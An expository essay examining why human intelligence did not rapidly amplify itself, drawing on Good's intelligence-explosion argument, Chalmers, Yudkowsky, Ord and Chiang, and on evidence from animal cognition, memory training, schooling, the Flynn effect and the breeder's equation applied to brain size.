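# Why human intelligence did not rapidly amplify itself

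## What would it have meant for human intelligence to amplify itself?

Self-amplification of intelligence is a feedback loop in which a being uses its problem-solving ability to improve that same ability, then uses the improved ability to improve it further. Humans look like natural candidates because they plan, teach, make tools and think about thinking. Most people can talk about memory, attention and skill, and know that these have something to do with the brain. Yet *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 300,000 years, and for more than nine-tenths of that time people lived by hunting and gathering, with no sign of runaway growth in their mental powers.

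The question took its present form in an argument about machines by the British statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1966) imagined a machine that far surpasses the cleverest human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better machine than its makers could, and the better machine could design a better one again. Good thought that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow, meaning that intelligence would amplify itself fast enough to far exceed its starting level.

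Little in this reasoning depends on the designer being a machine. It needs a designer that can improve its own ability to design. Humans were already intelligent designers, so why did they not set off an intelligence explosion? François Chollet, an AI researcher who rejects Good's conclusion, raised this question in a 2017 essay. In a passage quoted by Mind Matters (2018), he observed that none of the billions of human brains that have come and gone has designed an intelligence greater than itself, and he inferred that no single human brain can.

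The observation is correct, but it doesn't support so strong an inference. Chollet treats each life as another trial of the same experiment, but nearly all of those billions of people lived before anyone knew that neurons existed, and hardly any of them tried. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) distinguishes the capacity to create greater intelligence from the use of that capacity, which disaster, lack of interest or active prevention can block. Much of the human case falls on the blurry border between the two, where, as Chalmers admits, someone without the necessary resources might count as lacking the capacity or merely the occasion to use it.

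### Which intelligence?

Scientific American's *The Limits of Intelligence* calls intelligence hard to measure and even to define, and the choice of definition matters a good deal here. *Against the singularity hypothesis*, a philosophical critique of Good's idea, asks its defenders to name the quantity that is supposed to grow, and to show that its growth accelerates and that the acceleration produces a break in history. For humans there are two obvious quantities. One is individual problem-solving ability, meaning what a person can work out with their own brain, including how to solve new problems. The other is what a whole society can do.

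Individual and social measures of intelligence can differ completely. In his 2021 essay *Why computers won't make themselves smarter*, the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang uses IQ as a convenient single number to consider what repeated self-improvement would look like in people, though he doesn't endorse IQ tests. In a passage reproduced by Choe Lab (2021), he argues that people are no more intelligent than they used to be but have more cognitive tools, such as double-entry bookkeeping and Cartesian coordinates, which help them invent stronger ones. Chiang therefore finds no amplification in individuals but a good deal in society. Chollet also objected that the explosion story equates intelligence with the ability of individual agents. *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), from MIRI, an institute that takes Good's idea seriously, questions what the word "individual"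 adds to that objection. It adds something for humans, at least, because a brain and a library improve by different means and at different speeds.

Abstract concepts make it puzzling that human intelligence did not rapidly amplify itself. An abstract concept is a mental category defined by relations or rules rather than appearance, such as "same", "cause" or "thirty-seven". "Memory" is another. Anyone who has the concept of memory can notice that their own is poor and wish it were better, which looks like the first step towards improving it.

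### What the loop needs

To amplify itself, an intelligence has to find a change that would improve it, which requires knowing how it works. According to the abstract of Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, even designing an ultraintelligent machine requires a better understanding of the human brain or of human thought. The intelligence also has to be able to make the change. A person might correctly conclude that holding ten items in mind would be better than holding five and still have no way to do it.

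Human intelligence has lacked what Chalmers calls an extendible method of producing intelligence, meaning one that its users can easily improve to get more intelligent results. Computer programs are usually extendible, because programmers can revise them. The standard way of making a human-level intelligence is biological reproduction, and Chalmers doubts that it is extendible, because having better sex does not produce more intelligent children. He allows that genetic engineering might change this.

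Each gain in intelligence also has to help produce the next one. Good's argument rests on a crucial assumption that Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, which is that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. If a designer is 10% more intelligent than its own maker, the system it designs should show a similar improvement over the designer. Chalmers lists several ways the thesis might fail. Intelligence might have an upper limit. A more intelligent being might be no better at designing intelligent beings. Or returns might diminish, with a 10% gain yielding only 5% in the next generation, then 2.5%. In that last case, the gains would compound to a limit about 21% above the starting level, and faster generations would approach that limit sooner but not raise it.

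Chalmers also shows that the argument doesn't need a general measure of intelligence. It needs only a capacity whose increase brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to create systems with that capacity. He calls such a capacity self-amplifying, and he thinks many capacities people care about are not. Human abilities don't easily meet this test. A hunter with a better memory may track game better and teach more, but unless that memory also helps someone to improve memory, the gain won't lead to further gains in memory.

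The remaining factor is the generation time, the time that one turn of the loop takes, and its effect is easy to underrate. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky 2013) compares returns on intelligence with the neutron multiplication factor, *k*, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron produces by causing fissions. A reaction grows exponentially if *k* is above 1 and dies away if it is below 1. In the first human-made chain reaction, at Chicago in December 1942, *k* was 1.0006 and the neutron level doubled every two minutes. About 0.6% of the neutrons emerged late, from the further breakdown of fission products. Without them, *k* would have been 0.9946, too low to sustain the reaction. Yudkowsky notes that if the prompt neutrons, those released immediately by fission, had reached a *k* of 1.0006 on their own, the shorter generation time would have made the level double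 every tenth of a second.

At that value of *k*, a doubling takes about 1,155 turns in both cases. The gain per turn is the same, and the two reactions differ only in how long the average turn lasts. Enrico Fermi's team could shut down the slower reaction by hand, but the faster one would have killed them. Yudkowsky adds that he is not arguing by analogy, since uranium atoms are not intelligent. The same arithmetic still applies to intelligence that amplifies itself.

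### The same gain at two speeds

Suppose each turn of a loop raises problem-solving ability by 10%, and the next turn starts from the new level. After *n* turns, ability is 1.1ⁿ times its starting level. It more than doubles after eight turns and reaches about 142 times its starting level after 52.

If a turn takes a week, the doubling takes less than two months and the 142-fold increase takes a year. If a turn takes 25 years, roughly a human generation, the doubling takes 200 years and the 142-fold increase takes 1,300. Someone who watched the slow loop for a lifetime would see two or three modest improvements and might not realize they were part of a loop.

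But slow turns cannot be the whole explanation for humans, because humans had so many of them. Three hundred thousand years is enough time for about 12,000 turns of 25 years each. Even a gain of 0.1% per turn, compounded, would have multiplied ability by roughly 160,000. Human intelligence did not grow nearly that much, so the gains must have been far smaller, or they came and went, or they ran into diminishing returns.

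The multiples in the example are meant to show how turns compound, not to measure anyone's intelligence. Toby Ord (2026) discusses the problem of measuring intelligence in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, a mathematical study of feedback in AI research. Intelligence has no agreed definition, and even an agreed ranking would not settle what numbers to attach to it. Progress in computer chess, for example, is roughly linear on the Elo rating scale but exponential in the odds of beating a fixed opponent. A figure such as "ten per cent more intelligent" likewise depends on the choice of scale.

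The usual models of self-amplification treat feedback as continuous, so each gain starts contributing to the next at once. In such models, if the rate of growth rises with the square of ability, ability reaches infinity at a definite date, which appears on a graph as a vertical asymptote. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord instead models growth as a series of separate turns, each of which takes some time. If ability starts at 1 and every turn adds the square of the current level, it grows to 2, 6, 42 and 1,806, then passes three million on the fifth turn. This is much faster than exponential growth, but every value is finite. Ord's main result is that there is no vertical asymptote if turns have a fixed or minimum length, however large the gains, because only finitely many turns fit into any finite period.

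An asymptote requires turns that shrink towards zero quickly enough for infinitely many of them to fit into a finite period. If the first takes two years, the next one year, the next six months and so on, they all finish within four years. A loop that runs through human births cannot speed up like this, because each turn has to wait for a child to grow up, and greater intelligence does not make children mature much faster. Ord's result therefore rules out an asymptote for any such loop. It leaves open an explosion in Good's looser sense, since even 25-year turns, with growing gains, would have made people far more intelligent than the first *Homo sapiens* within a few centuries. Explaining why that did not happen requires looking at the gains and at what produced them.

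### Three loops

Human intelligence could have amplified itself in at least three ways, which differ in what changes and in how long each cycle of improvement takes.

In the learning loop, a person uses their mind to improve it within one lifetime. Someone who finds a better way of memorising can use it to learn the next skill, and each turn of the loop might take days or weeks. This is the closest human counterpart to a machine that revises itself, but the loop ends when the person dies, and their children start again from the beginning.

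The genetic loop is change in inherited brain traits over generations, through natural selection or deliberate choice. It can alter the brain itself and pass the alteration on, but each turn takes a generation, the average age of parents when their children are born. Whether selection alone counts as self-amplification is debatable. Chalmers grants that evolution might be an indirect example, in which less intelligent creatures give rise to more intelligent ones by reproduction and selection, but he reserves "creation" for something more direct. The loop is properly self-amplifying only if greater intelligence speeds up or strengthens the next round of genetic change, for instance because people choose the changes. In *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), Marcus Hutter doubts that even drugs and genetic engineering could take a biological brain as far as what he calls a singularity, but he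 says so in one sentence and gives no argument.

In the cultural loop, which is the one Chiang has in mind, people use knowledge, tools and institutions to create more of them. Chollet holds a stronger version. According to a summary that Crivello quotes in *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*, human intelligence resides largely in civilisation, which has been improving itself for a long time. A blog post from the Uehiro Centre, an ethics institute at Oxford, suggests that human development may have had its own singularity, which began when people realised that other creatures are intelligent. Culture has an advantage over learning, since what one person works out can outlive them. Its weakness, for Good's argument, is that its gains stayed outside the brain. In his case for explosive machine intelligence, Yudkowsky points out that people had no way to use the gains from agriculture, science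 and computers to give themselves larger brains, faster neurons or better neural circuitry.

### A short chronology

The three loops operated over very different timescales. Brain volume rose over about two million years, while most familiar products of culture date from the last few per cent of the time since *Homo sapiens* appeared. Older accounts put a shorter gap between the appearance of our species and these products. Scientific American's *The Emergence of Intelligence* dates people who looked like us to about 200,000 years ago and a "creative explosion" to about 50,000 years ago. Fossils from Jebel Irhoud in Morocco have since pushed the date for *Homo sapiens* back by 100,000 years, and beads and engravings suggest that symbolic behaviour also began earlier. The dates below are approximate.

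| Years ago | Development |
|---|---|
| 2.4 million | *Homo habilis*, with a brain of about 600 cm³ |
| Nearly 2 million | *Homo erectus* appears; brains in this species average around 1,000 cm³ |
| 300,000 | Earliest known *Homo sapiens*; living people average roughly 1,300 cm³, somewhat less than Neanderthals, who averaged about 1,500 |
| More than 70,000 | Shell beads and engraved ochre in Africa |
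| More than 35,000 | Figurines, cave paintings and bone flutes in Europe |
| 12,000 | Farming |
| 9,000 | First large settlements |
| 5,000 | Writing |
| 400 | Modern experimental science |

Assuming 25 years per generation, about 480 of the 12,000 generations of *Homo sapiens* have lived since farming began, 200 since the first writing, and 16 since the start of modern science.

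## Why did grasping abstract concepts not let people improve their own minds?

Having a concept of the mind gives people surprisingly little control over the mind itself. Being able to think about memory in general therefore helps less than it seems to in starting the learning loop, which should have been the fastest of the three. The ability to form abstract concepts is also less distinctively human than it looks.

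### Abstract concepts in other animals

"Same" and "different" are the abstract concepts that psychologists test most often, because an animal can show that it has them without speaking. It sees two items and makes one response if they match and another if they don't. The important trials use items that the animal has never seen, so that it can't rely on memorised colours and shapes. *Comparative Cognition Research Demonstrates the Similarity between Humans and Other Animals*, a review, describes an experiment by Katz and Wright in which pigeons learned to peck a second photograph if it matched the first and a white square if it did not, and then applied the rule to new photographs. Honeybees can also recognise sameness and difference, and *Abstract concept learning in a simple neural network* describes a model of the insect brain that learns to do so. Since even bees can grasp an abstract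 concept, that ability can't by itself start an intelligence explosion.

A harder test uses relations between relations. The animal sees a sample pair of identical items, AA, and has to choose BB over CD. If the sample is two different items, EF, it has to choose GH over JJ. No item in the correct pair appears in the sample, so the animal can use only the relation between the items to choose.

Penn, Holyoak and Povinelli (2008), in *Darwin's mistake*, argued that an animal could pass even this test without a concept of sameness. It could estimate how varied each display looks and pick the one that is about as varied as the sample. One measure of variety is Shannon entropy, −Σ *pᵢ* log₂ *pᵢ*, where *pᵢ* is the share of the display made up of items of kind *i*. Sixteen identical icons score 0 and sixteen different icons score 4. Two identical icons also score 0, but two different ones score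 only 1. Fagot and colleagues had trained two baboons and two people on displays of 16 icons and then cut the sample to two icons. The people did about as well as before. The baboons still succeeded when the two icons were the same but fell to chance when they differed, as expected if they were comparing variety and found a small amount hard to tell from none.

Learning also carried over poorly from one kind of sameness to another. Baboons that could already judge whether two objects looked the same, and could sort objects into food and non-food, needed an average of 14,576 more trials before they could judge with 80% accuracy whether two new objects belonged to the same category. Penn and colleagues conclude that only humans grasp the roles that things play in a relation, regardless of what the things look like. In "John loves Mary", for example, John and Mary have different roles. Preschool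 children can see that a bird is to its nest as a dog is to its doghouse. The best evidence against this view came from one chimpanzee, Sarah, who seemed in 1981 to recognise that a padlock is to a key as a tin can is to a tin opener. Nobody had replicated that result by 2008. When other researchers retested her on analogies between geometric shapes, she turned out to be matching the number of changes, so she treated a change of colour and shape as equivalent to a change of size and fill.

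Later evidence has weakened part of this case. For *Crows Spontaneously Exhibit Analogical Reasoning* (2015), Smirnova, Zorina and colleagues taught two hooded crows to choose the card that matched a sample in colour, shape or number, then gave them the harder test with no further training. Both cups now contained mealworms, so the crows got food whichever they chose and could not learn the right answer from the reward. In the first sessions with size, shape and colour, they chose the matching relation on 56 of 72 trials. The displays contained only two items, the number at which Fagot's baboons had failed. The birds might still have been comparing variety, and Smirnova and colleagues warn against assuming that crows solve the problem as people do. In a later paper, *How do crows and parrots come to spontaneously perceive relations-between-relations?*, they suggest that success may depend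 on the kind of matching an animal has already practised. In his 2008 reply to Penn, *On possible discontinuities between human and nonhuman minds*, Edward Wasserman, a member of the crow team, had similarly proposed that animals might show more advanced relational thought if they had the right experiences first.

Bermúdez (2008), in *The reinterpretation hypothesis*, raises a philosophical objection that Penn's 2008 paper redescribes the gap between human and animal minds without explaining it. That seems right about where the gap came from. But the description is enough for asking why people's skill with relations led to so little self-improvement, because even critics of Penn's explanation mostly accept that people are far better than other animals at handling relations.

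### Concepts that depend on words

Gentner and Christie (2008), replying to Penn and colleagues, agree that humans have an advantage in relational thought but credit much of it to language and other symbols. In a 1997 experiment, five chimpanzees took the harder matching test with pairs of items. Four had trained with symbols, and only those four passed. Three-year-old children choose at random on the same test, but do far better if the experimenter gives the relation a name, even a made-up one. The crows had no such symbols, so words can't be necessary for matching relations, but they may still be necessary for much of what people go on to do with relations.

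Gentner and Christie describe a positive feedback cycle between language and relational ability. Children use analogy to learn words such as "above", and the words make further analogies easier to see. Preschoolers who heard *top*, *middle* and *bottom* while comparing two arrays with three tiers each became better at matching positions between them, and kept the advantage days later without hearing the words again.

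This is a small learning loop. It probably stops because other people invented nearly all the words, so a child who has learned the existing ones has to wait for somebody to invent more. Inventing them alone is hard. Some deaf children in Turkey who had no access to a conventional language had made up their own gesture systems, but these apparently lacked consistent terms for spatial relations. The children did substantially worse at matching positions than hearing children who had done equally well on a simpler spatial task.

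Exact large numbers show the same dependence. Yudkowsky gives thirty-seven as an example of a concept that people can grasp and chimpanzees cannot represent, but people without a counting system have trouble with it too. The Pirahã of the Brazilian Amazon have a number system that amounts to "one, two, many", and Gentner and Christie cite research by Peter Gordon that found they have deficits in handling quantities. Gentner and Christie mention similar deficits among deaf people in Nicaragua whose invented sign systems lack a systematic way to count.

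Psychologists disagree about what people cannot do without number words. In *Number as a Cognitive Technology*, Frank and colleagues (2008) found that Pirahã adults could match the number of objects in an experimenter's row, up to ten, while the row stayed in view, but made errors once it was out of sight. Frank and colleagues concluded that people can recognise an exact match without number words, and that the words are a tool for storing and comparing exact quantities.

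On either account, "thirty-seven" is partly a public invention. English speakers build it from a short list of words and a rule for combining tens and units, and a child who has learned the rule can go on to thirty-eight without any new insight. Human brains seem unusually ready to learn such a system. Chimpanzees that learn numerals have tended to need fresh training for each new one, whereas children who have mastered the first three or four soon work out how the list continues. But the system has to exist before anyone can learn it. "Neuron" and "working memory" were invented much later than counting, so for most of history anyone who wanted a better mind lacked the concepts needed to identify what to improve.

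### A threshold of generality

Perhaps humans crossed a threshold and became able, in principle, to think about anything. Hall (2007), in *Self-improving AI*, considers a strong version of this idea. He calls a program or mind "universal" if it can learn well enough to improve itself without limit. The term comes from computing, where a universal machine can run any program. Hall distinguishes universality from speed and from the ability to build one's equal, because a mind might design another just as good as itself and never get further.

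Animals are an obvious argument against universality. Chimpanzees learn a lot, but the concepts they can form have a clear ceiling. People may have a ceiling too, since they learn rapidly in childhood and then settle into a fairly stable understanding of the world. Hall accepts that humans show no runaway self-improvement. He also reports a more general argument for ceilings, which is that anything that learns quickly needs strong built-in assumptions, and the stronger these are, the less it can learn that doesn't fit them.

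Hall supports universality by observing that many people feel no set limit on what they could learn, given enough time. Nobody can visualise a four-dimensional object, but people can find other ways to represent one and predict its properties, and they get better at this with practice. The feeling is weak evidence, as Hall partly concedes, because a mind might be unaware of its own limits. He also argues that humans must have crossed some mental watershed, because they have achieved so much more than chimpanzees with almost the same genes. This argument is more persuasive, although a modest difference in individual ability could have had a very large effect once people began to pool what they knew.

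The scientific community finally convinces Hall, because it has no evident limit on what it can learn. He suspects that the average person falls just below universality and that an IQ of about 140 might be enough. He reasons that research scientists need roughly that score and that about 1% of people become scientists or engineers. This is weak support for a threshold. On a scale with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, about four people in a thousand score above 140. That is more than a million people in the United States alone, and none of them has rapidly improved their own intelligence. Hall could reply that slow memory and early death stop them, but then those limits are the explanation and the threshold adds little.

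Greg Egan's novel *Schild's Ladder* (2002) goes further than Hall. As Yudkowsky describes it, the novel is set in a future where a "General Intelligence Theorem" holds that any mind at the human level can think about anything thinkable. No more generality can be gained, and superintelligences don't exist even though human-level minds run on fast computers. The Church–Turing thesis evidently inspired this fictional theorem. The thesis, a real principle in the theory of computation, implies that a universal computer can simulate any other computer if it has enough time and memory. If the laws of physics are computable, a patient person with a pencil and unlimited paper could simulate any physical object, including a much better brain than their own.

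Yudkowsky replies that simulating a mind is not the same as understanding what it understands. He thinks some people probably cannot learn linear algebra. If such a person were immortal and never got bored, they could simulate the mathematician John von Neumann by hand on a very long paper tape. The tape would then contain representations suited to linear algebra, but the person's brain would not. An immortal mouse and most complex systems would also pass this test of generality.

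Working through the tape leaves the person no better at linear algebra, even if, as a defender of the theorem might argue, the person and the tape together understand it. Philosophers have made the same argument about John Searle's Chinese Room, a thought experiment in which a man who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following written rules. The person would also need about 32 million years to find out what von Neumann thought in one second, if that second of thinking takes 10¹⁵ elementary operations and the person performs one operation per second.

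So a threshold does little to explain why people failed to amplify their intelligence. If something like Egan's theorem is true, people could gain no new kinds of thought, but they could still have come to think much faster or hold more in mind, and they did neither. If it is false, they had even more room to improve.

### Why a concept of thought gives no access to the brain

Introspection shows people some of the results of mental processes but very little about how those processes work. Someone who can't recall a name knows that they have forgotten it, but no amount of concentration will show them which neurons failed to become active, or even that neurons are involved. If introspection revealed mental machinery, people should at least have known which organ it was in. Yet Aristotle, a careful anatomist by the standards of his time, located thought in the heart and supposed that the brain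 cooled the blood. Strong evidence that the brain consists of separate nerve cells came only in the late 1880s, and Santiago Ramón y Cajal needed a microscope and a silver stain to produce it.

People are often wrong even about why they made a simple choice. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) describe asking shoppers to pick the best of four pairs of stockings. The pairs were identical, but the shoppers strongly favoured the one furthest to the right. When asked why, they cited the quality of the stockings, and none volunteered position as a reason. If people miss such a simple influence when they introspect, they are not going to discover how to redesign their memory that way.

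Learning changes the brain, but the learner controls only part of that change. When a violinist practises, some connections between neurons strengthen and others weaken. The violinist chooses what to practise, but biological rules determine which connections change and by how much, and practising more can't revise those rules. A person's knowledge and skills therefore grow while the process that acquires them stays roughly the same. Study habits and memory tricks can make better use of that process, but they don't replace it with a better one.

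Nobody can copy an improved mind either. A chess master can publish her games and explain her plans, but she can't pass on the trained perception that lets her spot a good move at a glance. Without copies, experiments are also risky, because people can't restore an earlier version of their brain the way a programmer can restore yesterday's version of a program. Prehistoric people opened one another's skulls, and some of the patients survived. They could therefore reach the brain thousands of years ago, but they couldn't have known what to change in it.

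### Chiang's argument from IQ, and his roundworm

In his 2021 essay against self-improving computers, Chiang considers whether the most intelligent people could improve other people's brains, even if they can't improve their own. He points out that many people have IQs of 130 and some have IQs of 160, yet none of them has worked out how to raise someone's IQ from 70 to 100. That ought to be easier than making a person more intelligent than anyone alive. He adds that they haven't managed to make animals more intelligent either. If intelligence could solve the problem of raising intelligence, one would expect some successes in these easier cases.

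Some biological interventions have protected or improved mental ability. Babies with phenylketonuria, an inherited disorder, cannot properly break down one of the building blocks of protein, and without treatment most develop severe intellectual disability. Since the 1960s, doctors have tested newborns for it and put those affected on a special diet, and most now grow up with intelligence in the normal range. Adding iodine to salt has prevented a great deal of milder impairment. In 1999, Joe Tsien's group at Princeton reported that mice with an altered gene for a brain receptor learned several tasks faster than ordinary mice and remembered them longer.

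These cases show that people can sometimes improve a brain without understanding most of how it works. Chiang anticipates this possibility but doubts that anyone has found many good ways to do it, and the evidence supports him better here. The diet and the iodine prevent damage but do not lift a healthy brain beyond the normal human range, and a child saved from phenylketonuria is no better able than other people to discover the next treatment. The problem of scale also applies to IQ, because the step from 70 to 100 need not be the same size as the step from 130 to 160, or easier to bring about.

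Chiang is right that high intelligence alone doesn't enable people to raise intelligence, perhaps because they lacked the tools. Someone with an IQ of 160 in 1500 could not have diagnosed phenylketonuria, because nobody knew the necessary chemistry.

Chiang's other example is *Caenorhabditis elegans*, a roundworm about a millimetre long. Biologists know how its 302 neurons connect but still can't fully explain its behaviour. Chiang thinks that if people, with some 86 billion neurons each, find 302 this difficult to understand, their chances of understanding their own brains look poor.

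The comparison of neuron counts is weaker than it sounds, because many biologists can share the work of understanding the worm, and their main obstacle hasn't been a lack of brainpower. A wiring diagram shows which neurons touch, but not how strongly one affects another or what happens when chemical signals travel outside the wiring, so researchers have had to measure these separately. People can also improve a nervous system long before they fully understand it, as the mice show.

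The worm is more useful as evidence about the past. John White, Sydney Brenner and colleagues published its wiring diagram in 1986, after more than a decade of work with electron microscopes. They already knew what neurons were, and the worm has only 302 of them. A person with an equally good brain 50,000 years ago had no way to start such work.

### What deliberate improvement achieves

People could still practise, and some improved dramatically. *Acquisition of a Memory Skill* (Ericsson, Chase and Faloon, 1980) describes a student with an ordinary memory who spent about 230 hours repeating strings of random digits and increased his span from seven digits to 79. He was a keen runner and learned to turn groups of digits into race times, so that 3492 became 3 minutes 49.2 seconds, close to the world record for the mile. When the experimenters switched from digits to letters, his span dropped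 back to about six.

The student did much of what the learning loop requires. He found a limit in his own mind, invented a way around it and improved his performance elevenfold. But the method worked for digits and little else, and it gave him no general ability to invent more methods.

Psychologists call it "near transfer" when training on one task improves similar tasks, and "far transfer" when it improves abilities that look quite different. Training working memory, the ability to hold and use information over a few seconds, seemed a promising route to far transfer because people who do well on tests of it also tend to reason well. In one common exercise, a person watches a sequence of items and says whether each matches the one, say, three places earlier, and the gap grows as they improve. *Improving Fluid Intelligence with Training on Working Memory* (Au et al., 2015) pooled 20 studies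 of such exercises and found a gain in reasoning of about a quarter of a standard deviation, or three to four IQ points.

A larger analysis gives good reason to doubt even that. In *Working Memory Training Does Not Improve Performance on Measures of Intelligence or Other Measures of "Far Transfer"*, Melby-Lervåg, Redick and Hulme (2016) pooled 145 comparisons from 87 publications. Training reliably improved scores on other tests of working memory, but the evidence for wider gains was unconvincing in studies whose control groups also did some kind of training. Such control groups matter because people may score higher simply from expecting to improve. Bigger gains in working memory also did not go with bigger gains elsewhere, as they should have if working memory were driving improvements in reasoning.

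Schooling does better. *How Much Does Education Improve Intelligence?* (Ritchie and Tucker-Drob, 2018) combined 42 data sets covering more than 600,000 people. Children who already test well tend to stay in school longer, so simply comparing more and less educated people would be misleading. The paper therefore used studies that adjusted for earlier test scores, studies of laws that forced pupils to stay in school longer, and studies of children born just either side of the school-entry cut-off date. An extra year of education raised scores by roughly one to five IQ points, depending on the method. The benefit lasted into old age and appeared across every broad type of ability examined.

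That is probably the best-supported case of people deliberately raising intelligence. It leaves open whether school improves a general ability or many separate skills. Most of the studies estimate the effect of one extra year, so it would be rash to multiply that effect by twelve. Above all, nothing in them suggests that the points a child gains in one year make the next year more productive, which the learning loop would need.

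The best-known evidence that whole populations have improved is the Flynn effect, a long rise in average IQ scores named after the researcher James Flynn. In many countries, scores rose by about three points a decade for much of the twentieth century. Test publishers periodically reset the average to 100, which hides the trend. At that rate, scores would rise 30 points in a century, so an average person at the start would score about 70 by the standards at the end. Taken literally, this would mean that half of that person's contemporaries were intellectually disabled, which isn't credible.

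Scores rose most on tests of abstract reasoning and much less on tests of vocabulary or arithmetic. Flynn thought this was because modern schooling and work had taught people to take hypothetical problems seriously. He drew on interviews that the psychologist Alexander Luria conducted in Central Asia in the early 1930s. Luria told peasants who had never been to school that there are no camels in Germany and that a certain city is in Germany, then asked whether the city had camels. Some said they couldn't tell because they had never been there, though they could reason about things they had seen. Better nutrition and health probably also raised scores.

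The Flynn effect continued at a fairly steady pace for decades, then stalled or reversed in several rich countries. If it were self-amplifying, it should have accelerated as higher-scoring generations found better ways to raise the next. In *Flynn Effect and Its Reversal Are Both Environmentally Caused*, Bratsberg and Rogeberg (2018) found that Norwegian conscripts' test scores rose among men born up to the mid-1970s and fell among those born later. The same rise and fall appeared between brothers, so less intelligent parents having more children can't explain the decline. Results elsewhere are mixed. Among American adults who took an online test between 2006 and 2018, Dworak, Revelle and Condon (2023) found falling scores on several kinds of reasoning but rising scores on mentally rotating objects.

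### Limited time, computation and communication

The evidence so far shows large gains on narrow tasks, modest gains from schooling, and no sign that either compounds. Griffiths (2020) offers a possible explanation in *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations*. He argues that the problems human minds have to solve share three constraints. People have limited time, because a life contains fewer than a million hours; limited computation, because each person has one brain of fixed capacity; and limited communication, because no one can transfer the contents of one brain directly to another. These constraints make each other worse, since a short life leaves less time to use a fixed brain, and poor communication makes it harder to draw on other people's brains.

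Limited computation helps explain why practice produces such narrow gains. Griffiths compares ways of solving a Rubik's cube. Computers have found a solution of 20 moves or fewer from any starting position, but this required an enormous lookup table. The fastest human solvers take about 50 moves, but their methods fit into a short booklet. They memorise a few dozen to a few hundred sequences and work towards subgoals such as finishing one side. For a brain that can't get any bigger, the easiest way to improve is to find a good shortcut, and shortcuts work by exploiting the details of a particular task. The runner's race times are a shortcut of this sort. They relied on what he already knew and did not change how much his brain could hold at once.

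Time also limits learning indirectly, because new information is more useful to someone who will have many chances to use it. It therefore makes sense to explore early in life and rely on that knowledge later, which Griffiths mentions as a possible reason for human childhood. For the same reason, spending years on becoming a better learner makes less sense as an adult ages. For most of history, that practice would also have taken time away from finding food.

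Still, a lack of time alone can't explain why the learning loop stopped. Someone who is awake for 16 hours a day over 70 years has about 409,000 hours, enough for nearly 1,800 turns of the loop if each took as long as the runner's 230 hours of practice. If general problem-solving ability grew by just 1% per turn, compounding, it would increase about 50-million-fold. Nobody comes anywhere near that, and the calculation would still predict too much growth with a more realistic amount of time for practice. People have time for many turns, but almost none of the gain from each one carries over to the ability that drives the next.

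Most of what a person does achieve is then lost because people can pass on so little of it. Griffiths contrasts humans with computers, which can copy the results of learning directly from one system to another. People have to use teaching, language and writing, which he regards as ways of getting around the lack of a direct connection between brains. These methods work, and later generations could build on them, but they are slow, and each child has to be taught from the beginning, however much schooling the parents had.

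Griffiths points out that the same constraints apply to all animals, so they can't explain what is special about humans. They do explain much of what humans share with other animals, including the failure to improve their own brains from within. Assuming fixed capacity is a simplification, because brains change with age, health and practice. But until very recently, people could only get a larger or better-designed brain by being born with it.

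## How fast could natural selection raise intelligence?

Natural selection can improve brains without anyone understanding how they work. It only requires that people inherit different brains and that some of those differences affect how many children they raise. Each round of selection takes a generation, or about 25 years. Even so, selection of ordinary strength could in theory have produced all the growth of the human brain within a few thousand years, whereas that growth actually took about three million years.

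### The breeder's equation

Animal breeders and evolutionary biologists use a short formula to predict how far selection will shift a trait in one generation:

*R* = *h*² × *S*

The selection differential, *S*, is the difference between the average of the parents and the average of the whole population. Heritability, *h*², is the share of the variation in a trait within a population that is due to genetic differences. Multiplying the two gives the response, *R*, the change in the population's average from one generation to the next. If a farmer breeds only from rams and ewes whose fleeces are a kilogram heavier than the flock's average, and heritability is 0.4, the lambs' fleeces should be about 0.4 kilograms heavier than that average. The rest of the parents' advantage came from food, health, luck or combinations of genes that reproduction breaks up. Because of those combinations, *Phylogenetic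 divergence of cell biological features* counts only "additive" genetic variation towards heritability, meaning variation from gene effects that add together.

The formula relies on the parents' genetic values following a bell curve, as Houchmandzadeh (2013) points out in *An Alternative to the Breeder's and Lande's Equations*. This is reasonable for brain size and intelligence, since thousands of genetic variants each have a small effect on them.

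Biologists have also applied the equation to wild animals. *The role of selection and evolution in changing parturition date* covers 45 years in a red deer population and reports that females that gave birth earlier in the year bred more successfully over their lives. The selection differential was 1.37 days and heritability was 0.17, so births should become about a quarter of a day earlier per generation. The paper gives this response as 0.019 standard deviations, which makes the selection differential roughly a tenth of a standard deviation.

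Suppose the people who became parents had brains averaging a tenth of a standard deviation larger than their generation's mean. *Quantitative Genetic Modeling of Variation in Human Brain Morphology* (Baaré and colleagues, 2001), a brain-scan study of Dutch twins, estimated the heritability of whole-brain volume at about 0.9, so their children's brains would average 0.09 standard deviations above that mean. One standard deviation is about 10% of average brain size, so brains would grow by about 0.9% per generation. For intelligence, Haworth and colleagues (2010) estimated a heritability of 0.66 in 17-year-old twins, so equally strong selection would raise the average by about one IQ point per generation.

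These heritabilities come from well-fed modern populations. Where some children go hungry and others don't, more of the variation is environmental and heritability is probably lower. But even a heritability of 0.5 would allow average brain size to increase by 0.5% per generation.

Brain size can respond to selection at least this fast. Kotrschal and colleagues (2013) bred guppies for large or small brains relative to their bodies, and after two generations the lines differed by about 9% in relative brain size. The large-brained females did better on a test of telling quantities apart but had fewer offspring.

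### Three million years of skulls

The fossil record shows far slower growth. Gingerich (2022), in *Pattern and rate in the Plio-Pleistocene evolution of modern human brain size*, combined 14 earlier studies of hominins, the members of the human lineage since it split from that of chimpanzees. The data cover 233 fossils from the past 3.2 million years. The fitted trend in brain size rises from under 400 cm³ to about 1,400 cm³, or about 13 standard deviations, over 127,600 generations. That is 0.0001 standard deviations, or 0.001% of brain size, per generation. The calculation from deer and twins gave a rate nearly 900 times higher.

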